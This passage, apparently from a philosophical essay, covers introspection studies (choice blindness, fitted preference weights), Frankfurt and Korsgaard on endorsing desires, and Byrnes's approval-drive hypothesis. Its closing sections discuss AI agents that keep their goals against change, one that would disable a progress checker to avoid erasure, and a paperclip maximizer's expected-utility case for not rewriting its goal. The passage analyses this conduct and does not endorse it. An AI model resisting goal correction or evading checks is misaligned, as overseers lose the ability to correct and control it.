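If this explanation is correct, people can be right about their reasons when the common theory fits the case, but a stranger with the same theory will be right just as often. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor. They varied five facts about the applicant, including whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her and reported how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, guessed how such facts would affect someone's judgement.

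For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects of the five facts, but observers' guesses did about as well, at 0.98. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the reports correlated at only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the guesses were about as inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct report isn't evidence of awareness unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

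That is a good standard, but the study is a weak test of it. Each correlation compares only five facts, and the experimenters averaged the reports and the effects across many readers. If the spilled coffee annoyed one reader and charmed another, and both reported this correctly, their reports would cancel out in the average, and so would the effects.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues described a way to catch people giving false explanations for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice while looking at it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring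 trick with a hidden card to hand over the rejected face instead.

Two participants saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly. The other 118 noticed 46 of 354 swaps as they happened, or 13%. Even with unlimited time to choose and faces that looked quite different, people noticed no more than 27%. Counting the swaps that participants later claimed to have noticed raised the overall figure to at most 26%. Johansson and colleagues call this failure choice blindness.

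Most people explained the choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones for real choices. Some explanations could only be about the wrong face, as when a person who had chosen a blonde woman said he liked her dark hair. Others could only be about the face they had chosen, such as praise for the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph on the table. So at least some people still correctly remembered what had attracted them.

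Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swaps but were too embarrassed to mention them. The experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions and finally described an imaginary experiment in which someone secretly swaps the faces. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) found the same effect in shoppers who chose between jams or teas and then tasted or smelled the wrong one. They detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

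Choice blindness shows that people can sincerely give a reason that played no part in their choice, but not that they usually do. Someone who looks at a photograph and is asked "why did you choose her?" may simply look for what is attractive in the face. If the photographs were swapped, the answer describes the wrong woman. If they weren't, the same search may well turn up the features that decided the choice. True and false explanations would then sound alike.

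The experimenters had also roughly matched the faces in each pair for attractiveness, so many participants probably had only a slight preference for the one they chose. The result therefore doesn't show that people would also defend a career they hadn't chosen.

### Uncounted reasons and trivial causes

Many of the shoppers who denied that position affected their choice may have been right. Suppose that, from left to right, 10, 20, 30 and 40 out of 100 shoppers chose each pair. (These numbers are invented, but they fit the four-to-one ratio.) If position had no effect, about 25 would have chosen each. The difference could arise if position moved only 20 people from the two left-hand pairs to the two right-hand ones, so up to 80 of the 100 could have been right that it didn't change their choice. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some other influence may often have been more important than the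 one they were studying, and that some shoppers might have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish.

A shopper whose choice did depend on position might still have given a true reason that the experimenters didn't count. Perhaps the last pair felt finer to her because she came to it last. She would then be right that she chose it for how it felt, and wrong only about why it felt that way. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stocking study, draws a related distinction between a decision process and its psychological causes. It argues that sceptics have confused the two, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

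The distinction is sound, but it helps the shopper only if she noticed the feel of the stockings before she chose. If she thought of it afterwards, because the interviewer wanted an answer, she was wrong about the process too. We can't tell from the experiment which happened.

Another complaint is that the influences were trivial, which is fair about the stockings but not about all of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence. Something arbitrary has to settle a choice between identical stockings, and people had little reason to notice what it was. But Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a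 third mentioned the hint when he questioned them. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he knew to be useless as a hint, and all of them credited that instead. The swinging cord was hardly trivial to someone trying to solve the problem. However, Maier's subjects were mistaken about how they had found a means to their goal, and they presumably knew what the goal was.

Missing one cause also doesn't show that people miss causes in general. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they were bad at picking them, since their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than people's reports. That makes the selection less damaging, but it is still a poor way to estimate how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They grant that a man who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will give the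 right reason. They think he gets it from a theory about how people react to being hit, but their experiments don't establish this.

### Comparing reported weights with fitted ones

A fairer test would use influences that people care about and can see. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices, each between two imaginary rental homes. A table gave nine attributes of each home, such as its size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people reported how much they had cared about each attribute. Another group chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

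To check the reports, the researchers needed an independent estimate of each person's weights, meaning how much each attribute had counted in her choices. In the standard model, the value V of a home is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by its weight. The probability of choosing home A over home B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

where β is how consistently the person chooses the home with the higher value.

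Suppose Maria has to choose between home A, which scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B, which scores 0.3 and 0.8. The homes are otherwise alike. If her weights are 0.8 for size and 0.2 for the kitchen, A is ahead by 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. With a β of 5, the probability that she chooses A is about 0.86. If her weights are reversed, B is ahead by 0.36 and that probability is only about 0.14. Choosing A is therefore about six times as likely under the first set of weights as under the second. One choice is weak evidence, but given 100 choices, a computer can search for the weights that best account for all of them.

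The next step is to compare these fitted weights with Maria's report, and with the guess of a stranger who has watched her choose. Weights run from −1 to 1, and a negative weight means that she prefers less of something. With four attributes and invented numbers, the results might be:

| Attribute | Fitted to Maria's choices | Maria's report | Stranger's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
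| Kitchen | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Traffic nearby | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Garden | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Maria's report correlates with the fitted weights at 0.93 and is off by 0.15 on average. The stranger's guess correlates at 0.70 and is off by about 0.38. Maria exaggerated how much the kitchen mattered to her, but she knows she ignored the garden, which the stranger assumed she would want.

In the real experiments, the average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. These averages include people who relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. About half of those choosing homes did this. Without them, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues had also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. The average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted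 0.80 or higher.

People were less accurate in reporting how they had combined the attributes. 40% used the full weighted sum, and the rest took shortcuts, such as giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about. Between 35% and 47% of people correctly reported which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

Morris and colleagues then applied the standard that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. They showed observers every choice that one person had made and paid them extra for estimating that person's weights accurately. The people who had made the choices got no such bonus. The observers' average correlations were still lower, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts them at about 0.63 and 0.32. By Nisbett and Wilson's own criterion, then, people were aware of their weights. (Researchers have also compared reported with fitted weights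 in language models.)

People's advantage over observers might come from theories they already had about themselves rather than from introspection. Maria may have noticed over the years that small rooms make her miserable, and reported that without observing anything about her 100 choices. Nisbett and Wilson suggested asking people for their weights before they choose as well as after, which would help to separate these explanations. Morris and colleagues did not do this, but they found that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which counts somewhat against the explanation from prior theories.

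A more serious limitation is that the experiment made accuracy easy. The table named every attribute, and the instructions told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The model also had no weight for which side of the screen a home was on. If Maria slightly favoured the home on the right, as the shoppers favoured the stockings on the right, the analysis would have treated that as noise, and leaving it out of her report would not have lowered her accuracy score. So the results don't contradict the stocking study, because people may know how much they cared about the things they were considering and still miss an influence they weren't considering.

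The results also do not hold for every kind of choice. Farber (2026), in a student thesis, had 471 people make 27 choices between foods with nine attributes and then rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that had counted most in their choices, barely more than the 11% expected from picking at random. But 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed they needed many. If the fitted weights are mostly noise, even a perfectly accurate report won't match them. People may also be especially likely to report what they think they ought to care about when the choice is about food.

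### Knowing what one values and knowing why

Suppose Maria is right that size counted for a lot. Someone could still ask why it did. They might be asking what she wants the space for, or what made her care about space, such as growing up in a cramped flat. Morris and colleagues tested neither. A fitted weight of 0.8 describes how strongly size affected her choices, and it would be the same whether she wanted space for its own sake or so that her parents could visit.

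The weight also combines what she values with what she believes, which the penicillin system kept separate as U and P. If Maria wants space for her parents' visits and learns that they will never travel, she will put less weight on size, even though she still wants to see them just as much. So people can report their weights accurately without reporting any terminal goal.

Still, the finding suggests a favorable answer to the second of the four questions, whether a goal's owner can report it. If people can say fairly accurately how much they care about size or traffic, there is no obvious reason they couldn't say how much they care about their parents. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. They doubt people's knowledge of the processes that produce them. A terminal goal is something a person wants, so it belongs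 with the things Nisbett and Wilson think people can report.

Whether a goal is terminal is harder to report, because that depends on why the person wants it. Maria could be certain that she wants a large home and wrong about whether she wants it for the sake of something else. People can most easily mistake a plausible theory for an observation when they explain why they want something. The woman who traced her taste in chips to self-esteem gave an answer that most people in her culture would find sensible and that a stranger might have guessed.

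The other meaning of the question, where a goal came from, matters less here. The boy who craved salt wanted it for its own sake without knowing what had caused the craving. His ignorance is relevant to the fourth question, who or what set the goal. Similarly, position effects show that something outside a person's awareness can influence a choice, but the shoppers presumably didn't have a goal of owning the stockings on the right.

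Experimenters could use fitted weights to help find out whether a goal is terminal if they also varied what the attributes were good for. They could offer Maria homes with a free guest flat next door, and first ask her to predict how much size would matter to her in that case. If her weight on size fell close to zero, she had wanted the space for visitors. If it stayed at 0.8, she wanted it for some other reason or for its own sake.

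## The willing and the unwilling addict: endorsing or rejecting one's own desires

Even if Maria found out that she wants a large home for its own sake, she might think this greedy and wish that size mattered less to her. Her fitted weight would be 0.8 whether or not she felt this way. According to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, the ability to take sides among one's own desires is what makes someone a person.

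### Three addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt imagines three addicts who crave a drug equally and all take it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He also has a desire to abstain and wants it to win, but his craving is always stronger. The willing addict is happy with his craving. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, a summary on a university website, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back if a desire to abstain ever took over. Frankfurt calls the third addict a wanton. His desires may conflict too, but he doesn't care which of them wins.

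A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats addicts and would like to know what their craving feels like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want that desire to move him to take it. Frankfurt uses a narrower term, second-order volition, for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. The willing addict has a second-order volition in favour of his craving, the unwilling addict has one against it, and the wanton has none.

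Frankfurt thinks all nonhuman animals and small children are wantons. A wanton may still reason very well about how to get what he wants, but he never considers whether it is worth wanting. MYCIN was like this, as far as a program can be. It reasoned competently from Rule 092 but had no step for evaluating the rule.

The three addicts look the same to an observer, but offering them a pill that permanently removes the craving would help tell them apart. The unwilling addict would take it and the willing addict would refuse. An observer would learn less from the wanton's choice, because he might take the pill to stay out of prison. Scott Alexander's button that removes the urge to eat a cookie is the same test.

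### What endorses the endorsement?

The unwilling addict's wish to stay clean is itself a desire. If he needs a second-order volition before his craving can count as truly his, he would seem to need a third-order one before the second-order one counts, and so on without end. If he can stop at the second level, it isn't clear why his second-order volition represents what he really wants any more than the craving does. A puritanical relative may have instilled it in him, for example, and he may never have cared whether it overrides the craving.

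Frankfurt saw this problem in 1971. He answered that when a person commits himself decisively to one of his desires, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question open. Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that this rules out the question without answering it. If second-order volitions are just more desires, they add to the competing desires without showing which of them is the person's own.

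Watson proposed that values differ from desires in kind. A person's values are the ends that he, when calm and not deceiving himself, "articulates as definitive of the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". A desire need not come with any such judgement. Watson's examples include a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who has just lost and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Neither sees any value in doing so. On this view, the unwilling addict starts from the judgement that a life without the drug is better, not from an opinion about his desires. He wants to lose the craving because it gets in the way of that life.

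Watson's account avoids the infinite regress. It also makes values declarative, because it defines them as what a person could put into words in a calm moment. But people can also disagree with their own value judgements. A woman who grew up in a strict sect might still judge that dancing is wrong and wish she could stop. In 1987 Watson conceded that someone can throw himself into something he doesn't think best, without regret, because it is fun.

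Frankfurt returned to the regress in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), where he compared the person to someone checking a sum. She could keep checking forever, but if she stops because she is confident that further checks would give the same result, her stopping isn't arbitrary. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992) he added that being satisfied with a desire is only the absence of any tendency to change how things are, not a further attitude that would itself need endorsing. Someone might lack that tendency because he is depressed or worn out, so Frankfurt requires that the absence come from the person's understanding of his own condition.

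The comparison with arithmetic helps less than it seems to, because repeating a sum gives evidence about its right answer, and Frankfurt doesn't claim that there is a right answer about which desires to side with. He does explain why people stop asking. Hume's man, who could give no further reason for hating pain, had presumably stopped in the same way, because he was satisfied. A thoroughly indoctrinated man could also understand his condition perfectly and be satisfied with it. Frankfurt accepted this consequence because he thought it irrelevant how a person had come to side with a desire.

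### Korsgaard's answer to Hume

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that reflection can show which desires are reasons to act, as well as which ones a person sides with, and that it eventually leads to morality. Her argument can be summarized in five steps.

1. People can notice an impulse and step back from it. Once they have done so, the impulse no longer settles what they will do, and they have to decide whether it is a reason.
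2. To decide, they need a principle. Nobody else can impose it, since they could step back from that demand too, so they have to give it to themselves.
3. The principle comes from what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself, such as mother, doctor or citizen. A doctor has a reason to get up for a patient at night because she would otherwise be giving up something she takes herself to be.
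4. People can give up most of these identities. But they can't give up needing some identity, because that need comes from being human, an animal that reflects and must have reasons. So anyone who treats any of her identities as a source of reasons is already valuing her own humanity.
5. Reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are, so she can't treat her own humanity as a source of reasons and other people's as nothing.

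If the argument works, the man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger has made a mistake after all, even if he has no false beliefs about the world. Caring about his finger commits him to something that rules out his preference.

Korsgaard finds an early version of her test in Hume. Near the end of the *Treatise*, he says that our moral sense gains force when it reflects on itself and approves of the principles it comes from. For Hume, this is one set of feelings approving of another, but for Korsgaard, the reflecting person has authority over all her feelings.

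In a 1997 paper on instrumental reason, she also argues that Hume can't keep even the modest rule that people ought to take the means to their ends. A man who wants to be healthy, knows that exercise would make him healthy, and stays on the sofa has no false belief. If he is irrational, then at least one rule of reason is about something other than truth. Hume could reply that the man isn't irrational and just wants to stay on the sofa more. That reply is consistent, but it leaves Hume with no rules of reason about means, just as he has none about ends.

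The most serious Humean reply accepts much of the first three steps but goes no further. Sharon Street, in *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012), agrees that people's reasons depend on what they value and that reflection can reveal conflicts among their values. She denies that valuing in general commits anyone to a particular value. Her test case, taken from Allan Gibbard, is an ideally coherent Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer, knows all the facts and has thought his values through without finding any conflict. Korsgaard has to say that he contradicts himself somewhere.

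It's hard to find the contradiction. Suppose Caligula grants that he needs reasons and therefore values his own humanity. He could still treat everyone else's as something to use. The fifth step is supposed to rule this out, but reasons seem to be public only in the sense that others can understand them, and his victims do understand his. Korsgaard discusses a similar case, G. A. Cohen's Mafioso, who lives by a code of strength and honour. She concedes that the code really does oblige him, but thinks he has a deeper obligation to give it up, which he would discover if he kept reflecting. Street replies that where reflection leads him depends on the values he started with.

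Her argument also doesn't apply to the wanton, because he never evaluates his desires and so never faces the problem that a practical identity is supposed to solve.

### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

Frankfurt, Watson and Korsgaard all give some authority to a person's reflective side. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn to argue that the unreflective side is sometimes better.

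Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. His conscience torments him until he decides to turn Jim in, and he sets off in a canoe to do it. Two armed men looking for runaways ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black. He tries to tell the truth and can't. He says the man is white, then lets them think there is smallpox on board. Afterwards he concludes that he is too weak to do right.

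By Frankfurt's test, Huck is like an unwilling addict, because he acts from a kindness he would rather not act on. By Watson's test, he acts on a desire that conflicts with his values. Arpaly argues that Huck protects Jim because Jim is a person, which is the right reason, and not merely out of squeamishness or by luck. During their weeks on the raft, Huck has talked with Jim about his hopes and fears and has come to see him as a person like himself, although he has never put that conclusion into words. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit for protecting Jim, even though he is ashamed of it and doesn't know that his reason is a moral one.

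Frankfurt could fairly reply that he was explaining which desires are a person's own, not claiming that those desires are good, and that second-order volitions need not express a moral view. Arpaly is still right that endorsing a motive doesn't make it better. But we call Huck's sympathy the better motive by standards we ourselves endorse, and Huck might have reached those standards if he had questioned what the town had taught him instead of taking it for his conscience. His story is therefore stronger evidence against trusting whatever a person's reflection has produced so far than against reflection itself.

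### A reward for imagined approval

Huck's conscience reflects what his neighbours would think of him. If Steven Byrnes (2025) is right, this is typical. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he proposes that the desires people endorse come mostly from one innate drive, which he calls Approval Reward.

The drive works most strongly face to face. When someone and I are paying attention to each other, my brain issues a reward if she seems pleased and a punishment if she seems displeased. The response then generalises to times when she is absent and I only imagine what she would think. Byrnes suspects that this happens thousands of times a day, and that it is why people feel proud of following a rule when nobody can see them. On his account, someone's "true" desires are roughly the ones that would impress her friends and idols if they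 could read her mind.

To explain why such a drive is needed, he identifies three possible effects of wanting something.

1. The person may act on the desire and get X.
2. Other people may be able to read her mind and react to the desire itself.
3. Her own reward system may respond to what she is thinking, including the thought of wanting X.

If only the first effect existed, wanting candy would seem good to her exactly when getting candy did. By means-end reasoning, she would want to want whatever she wanted. Yet people commonly want candy and wish they didn't, or dislike homework and wish they liked it. The second effect exists because people hide their intentions imperfectly, but it is small. So Byrnes concludes that most desires about desires come from the third effect, which works through her own reward system because that system, unlike other people, has access to her thoughts.

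This would end the regress of endorsements. The unwilling addict rejects his craving because he feels ashamed when he imagines people he admires looking at it, and he feels ashamed because of an inborn mechanism that nothing endorses. Korsgaard would rightly object that this explains why people approve of some desires but doesn't tell them whether they should. Still, it would be a problem for her view if people's questioning of their desires came only from another drive.

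However, the argument has a gap, because a man who wants both heroin and a long life doesn't need an approval drive to wish his craving away. The craving makes him take heroin, which shortens his life, so he has a means-end reason to get rid of it. That reason is enough to make him an unwilling addict.

It is less clear that means-end reasoning can explain why the conflict is so one-sided. Heroin and the wish for a long life interfere with each other, so the addict should also sometimes wish he could stop caring about his health. Some addicts perhaps do, but most seem to regard the craving as the intruder. Byrnes can explain this, since the addict's friends and idols are on the side of health. Another explanation is that the craving is for the drug now, so it gives the addict no reason to plan what to want next year, while concern for his health does, because it is concern about next year.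 He would then plan around the long-range desire and see the craving as an obstacle, whatever anyone thought of either.

### Agents without the drive

Byrnes expects that an artificial agent that learns from rewards will have no approval drive unless its programmers deliberately build one, which nobody yet knows how to do. He makes an exception for language models, which imitate people and behave to some extent as if they had the drive. He thinks that secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules wouldn't work. Because the programmer can reward only what they notice, the robot would learn to want to be noticed following the rules and would take no pride in following them.

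An agent without the drive would want to want whatever it already wanted. It would therefore try to keep its present goals, and reflection would do little more than make it better at pursuing them. It could still have conflicting desires, and could in principle get more of X by ceasing to want Y. Byrnes tentatively thinks it would keep both, provided that each extra unit of X or Y matters less than the one before. Suppose, for example, that it has ten hours, makes one unit of either thing per hour, and has the utility function

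U = log X + log Y

Spending five hours on each gives a utility of log 5 + log 5, or about 3.2, while spending nine hours on X and one on Y gives about 2.2. If the agent erased its desire for Y, its future self would spend all ten hours on X, which is terrible judged by the desires the agent has now. So it would keep dividing its time, without seeing one desire as its real self and the other as a temptation.

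No experiment has tested this prediction on an artificial agent of the kind he has in mind. It follows fairly directly from his assumptions if every desire has diminishing returns. It is less secure with U = X + 2Y, because the agent would spend all its time on Y and lose nothing by dropping X, at least until circumstances changed.

### Is approval enough?

Approval clearly shapes what people do, but Byrnes's account also requires it to shape which of their own desires they endorse. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval has acted as reinforcement since early in human history and so helped norms to spread. However, the paper defines a norm minimally, as a regularity in behaviour, and a person can behave as his neighbours like without endorsing the desires he acts on.

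One reader of the post complained that a drive that can explain saving up for a car can explain nearly anything. Byrnes had argued that the saver already enjoys his pride in the plan when he tells his friends about it or imagines telling them, rather than putting up with something unpleasant now for a reward in three months. Another reader thought that getting closer to a goal could feel pleasant without anyone's approval, and mentioned ageing parents who had taken up exercise only partly to please their child. Byrnes agreed that approval is one of dozens of drives and that others can support long plans. For example, he may drive for an hour to buy food when he is hungry, even though he is embarrassed about it.

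Byrnes's hypothesis fits Huck's guilt well, and Huck's kindness might come from a separate drive of sympathy, which Byrnes also proposes. But just before the armed men appear, Jim calls out that Huck is the only white gentleman who ever kept his promise to him. If Huck had come to endorse protecting Jim, Byrnes could have attributed that to Jim's approval. The hypothesis can therefore explain either outcome unless it specifies in advance whose approval counts.

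A third reader reported experimenting on themselves by replacing the imagined judge with a fictional character of their choosing. They soon began to feel proud of acting selfishly, which had hardly ever happened before, and the deaths of loved ones stopped affecting them much. This is one anonymous report, but it's what one would expect if Byrnes is right, since a different judge produced different endorsements. It also raises the regress again, because something made this person want a different judge. By their own account, the change let many of their ordinary desires into the part of them that approves.

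Sociopaths should be the best human test of Byrnes's model, because he thinks they have little or no approval drive. If so, they should rarely want something and wish they didn't, except when one desire interferes with another. When a reader asked how his model handled sociopaths' desires about their desires, he replied that he didn't know. In May 2026 he added that their case made sense in his model after all. This is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been, but a researcher could still test the model by asking sociopaths and other people which of their desires they would remove.

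Another objection is that approval-seeking might be learned. Someone who tips in a restaurant he will never visit again may just have found that being well thought of usually benefits him. If so, a clever enough agent might learn to care about approval without an innate drive. Byrnes answers that people start caring about approval too early and too reliably for that, and that they keep caring even when they know that approval will have no practical effect. He adds that an intelligent agent learns when to drop a rule of thumb. He used to wear boots whenever it snowed, but now that he knows what they are for, he sometimes leaves them at home. Similarly, an agent that was decent only because decency was usually useful would learn to stop being decent when it wasn't.

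This reply is convincing about agents that can tell the exceptions apart. For people, it leaves out a point that another reader found in Adam Smith, who thought that people want to deserve praise, not just receive it. An imaginary audience can produce that wish in most cases, but it less easily explains someone who decides that everyone she admires is wrong. Byrnes can say that she now admires someone else, perhaps a historical figure or an ideal judge. But if she chose the judge because he agrees with her, his approval didn't cause her view.

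### Adopting a purpose after the fact

Other accounts of how people come by their stated values start from behaviour instead of approval. *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* suggests that a person looks back at what she has done, asks what a consistent agent would have been trying to achieve, and adopts the answer as her goal. The essay calls this the FIAT hypothesis, for "fictitious imputed adopted telos", where "telos" means purpose. The purpose is fictitious because her behaviour may have come from reflexes, habits and imitation. But once she adopts it, she pursues it further than reflexes, habits and imitation would have taken her.

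The blue-minimizing robot's side module did the first half of this when it concluded that it was on a quest against blue. If it could have taken control of the robot, it would have done the second half by going after the projector.

The essay's evidence includes the foot-in-the-door effect. People are much more likely to put a large, ugly sign in their front garden if they have earlier agreed to display a small one with a similar message. They may have inferred from that first step that they must care about the cause. The choice blindness experiments provide a closer test, because the imagined purpose in them was fictitious. In 2014 Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported that people choosing again between the same pairs of faces were more likely to pick the one they had first rejected if they had been tricked into believing they chose it. This is the right kind of effect, although a preference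 for a face is a small thing compared with a value.

*Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* describes problems with its own hypothesis. People who have done something good sometimes feel entitled to behave worse afterwards, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis suggests. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how people choose among interpretations. Infants look longer at snakes than at most things, and a child might later infer that snakes matter and must be dangerous. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why few children infer that snakes are good to eat, or that faces are dangerous, even though infants look longer at faces too.

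A related account holds that people turn their urges into goals they can state. Suppose a camper hears crunching in the forest at night and is on her guard before she has thought anything. The urge is non-declarative, but by reflecting on it she can form a rule to beware of such noises. She can teach the rule to her children or apply it in advance by camping away from a waterfall that would drown the noises out. She can then ask what the rule is for. If the answer is to avoid being ambushed, she will also watch for strange smells and movement in the grass, and she can ignore the urge in a forest she knows has no predators. Together with similar goals, avoiding ambush suggests a broader goal of staying alive, and she can repeat the process until she reaches something as general as human flourishing.

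The two accounts disagree about whether the camper is discovering anything. On the second, her urge already served a purpose, because learning or natural selection had kept it for its effects, and she can be right or wrong about what that purpose was. That seems correct for the first step or two, but doubtful for higher goals, because the same urges fit several possible top goals, as do the rules of Kowalski's louse. So by the time she arrives at human flourishing, she is choosing among purposes rather than discovering one.

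Both accounts therefore need some way to select an interpretation, and approval might provide it. For example, a man who has worked late for twenty years might have done so out of devotion to his family, love of money or a dislike of going home. If Byrnes is right, he will adopt whichever motive the people he admires would most respect, even if another fits his record better. If people instead look for the most coherent explanation, he will adopt the one that fits best. An experimenter could test these predictions by giving people a false but believable summary of their past choices that the least flattering motive explained best, then asking them some weeks later what they valued.

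## The paperclip maximizer: would an agent that knows its goal keep it?

An artificial agent with a single terminal goal might protect that goal from anyone who tried to change it, unlike the unwilling addict, who knows what he craves but would remove the craving if he could. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that cares only about how many paperclips there are. At first, many people think that a machine clever enough to turn the planet into paperclips would also be clever enough to see that doing so is stupid.

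### Bostrom's thesis without Hume

The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an answer to that reaction. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, so an AI might be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom thinks an AI with a simple goal like this would be easier to build than one with human values.

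He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Someone might object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would move it to act. If Hume is right that beliefs never motivate anyone by themselves, the objection fails. But Bostrom says his thesis doesn't depend on this view, because it could be true in three ways even if some beliefs do motivate.

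1. The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do.
2. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate by themselves.
3. It might be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires, and yet steer effectively towards some goal.

The first of these concedes the most to the objector but is still enough to answer the objection. Huckleberry Finn believed that he ought to turn Jim in and set out in the canoe to do it, but a stronger motive stopped him. A stronger motive could likewise stop a machine from doing what it believes it ought to do, and that motive could be much worse than Huck's.

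Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality. He borrows Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pain normally, except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position, since the man could still be superb at predicting and planning. Bostrom would answer Korsgaard the same way. If she could show that the coherent Caligula contradicts himself, that would prove he isn't fully rational, but it wouldn't prove he would be bad at running an empire.

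### Possible, stable or likely

Bostrom's thesis is only that such agents are possible. He says in a footnote that this doesn't mean anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choice. An argument that AI will destroy us for the sake of something like paperclips normally needs two further claims, that training would produce such an agent and that the agent would keep its goal as it learned more and rewrote its own program.

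People conflate these claims. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers defend the modest claim about possibility, then act as if they had shown that intelligence and motivation will be almost unrelated in practice, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than the argument warrants. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a strong form of the thesis that falls between these two claims. Under this form, an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. In its example, aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip, and people have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. The example shows that ordinary intelligence can plan for paperclips, but the people in it want money, so it doesn't show that a mind could want paperclips for their own sake.

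In *General purpose intelligence*, a draft he posted on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong defends a narrower thesis than Bostrom's, and defends it more fully. He says Bostrom's version is literally false because of goals like "I want to be an idiot!" His own version is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that isn't too complex to handle and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

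Part of Armstrong's case is theoretical. AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal agent, works with any utility function, but no computer could run it. He therefore imagines an agent with AIXI's powers designing the best AI that could exist in the real world for its goal. Someone who denies the thesis has to name a goal for which both this agent and a human society with a million years and enormous resources would fail to design such an AI. That is a strong claim, and nobody seems to have named a plausible goal.

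Armstrong also argues that such agents could be built from minds like ours. A person with a gun to his head will work hard at almost anything, so Armstrong suggests building this kind of threat into a program. A simple component would check progress towards the goal and threaten to erase the intelligent component if there wasn't enough. This argument is weaker, because the intelligent component wants to avoid erasure and makes paperclips only as a means. It would do better to disable the checker if it could. The program might behave like a paperclip maximizer for a while without any part of it having the terminal goal.

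Armstrong considers two ways his view could be wrong. There might be some goals that no superintelligence we design could have, or all superintelligences might converge on a few goals. He finds convergence far less plausible, because designers who saw it coming would do everything they could to prevent it.

### A calculation about changing one's goal

Suppose a paperclip maximizer is considering whether to rewrite its goal so that, from tomorrow, it cares only about preserving ecosystems. Like the system that decided about penicillin, it chooses using a utility function U and a set of probabilities, and its U counts paperclips. Suppose also that if it keeps its goal, it has a 0.9 probability of making a million paperclips and otherwise makes none. If it switches, its future self will make 5,000 paperclips for its field notes.

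EU(keep) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

EU(switch) = 5,000

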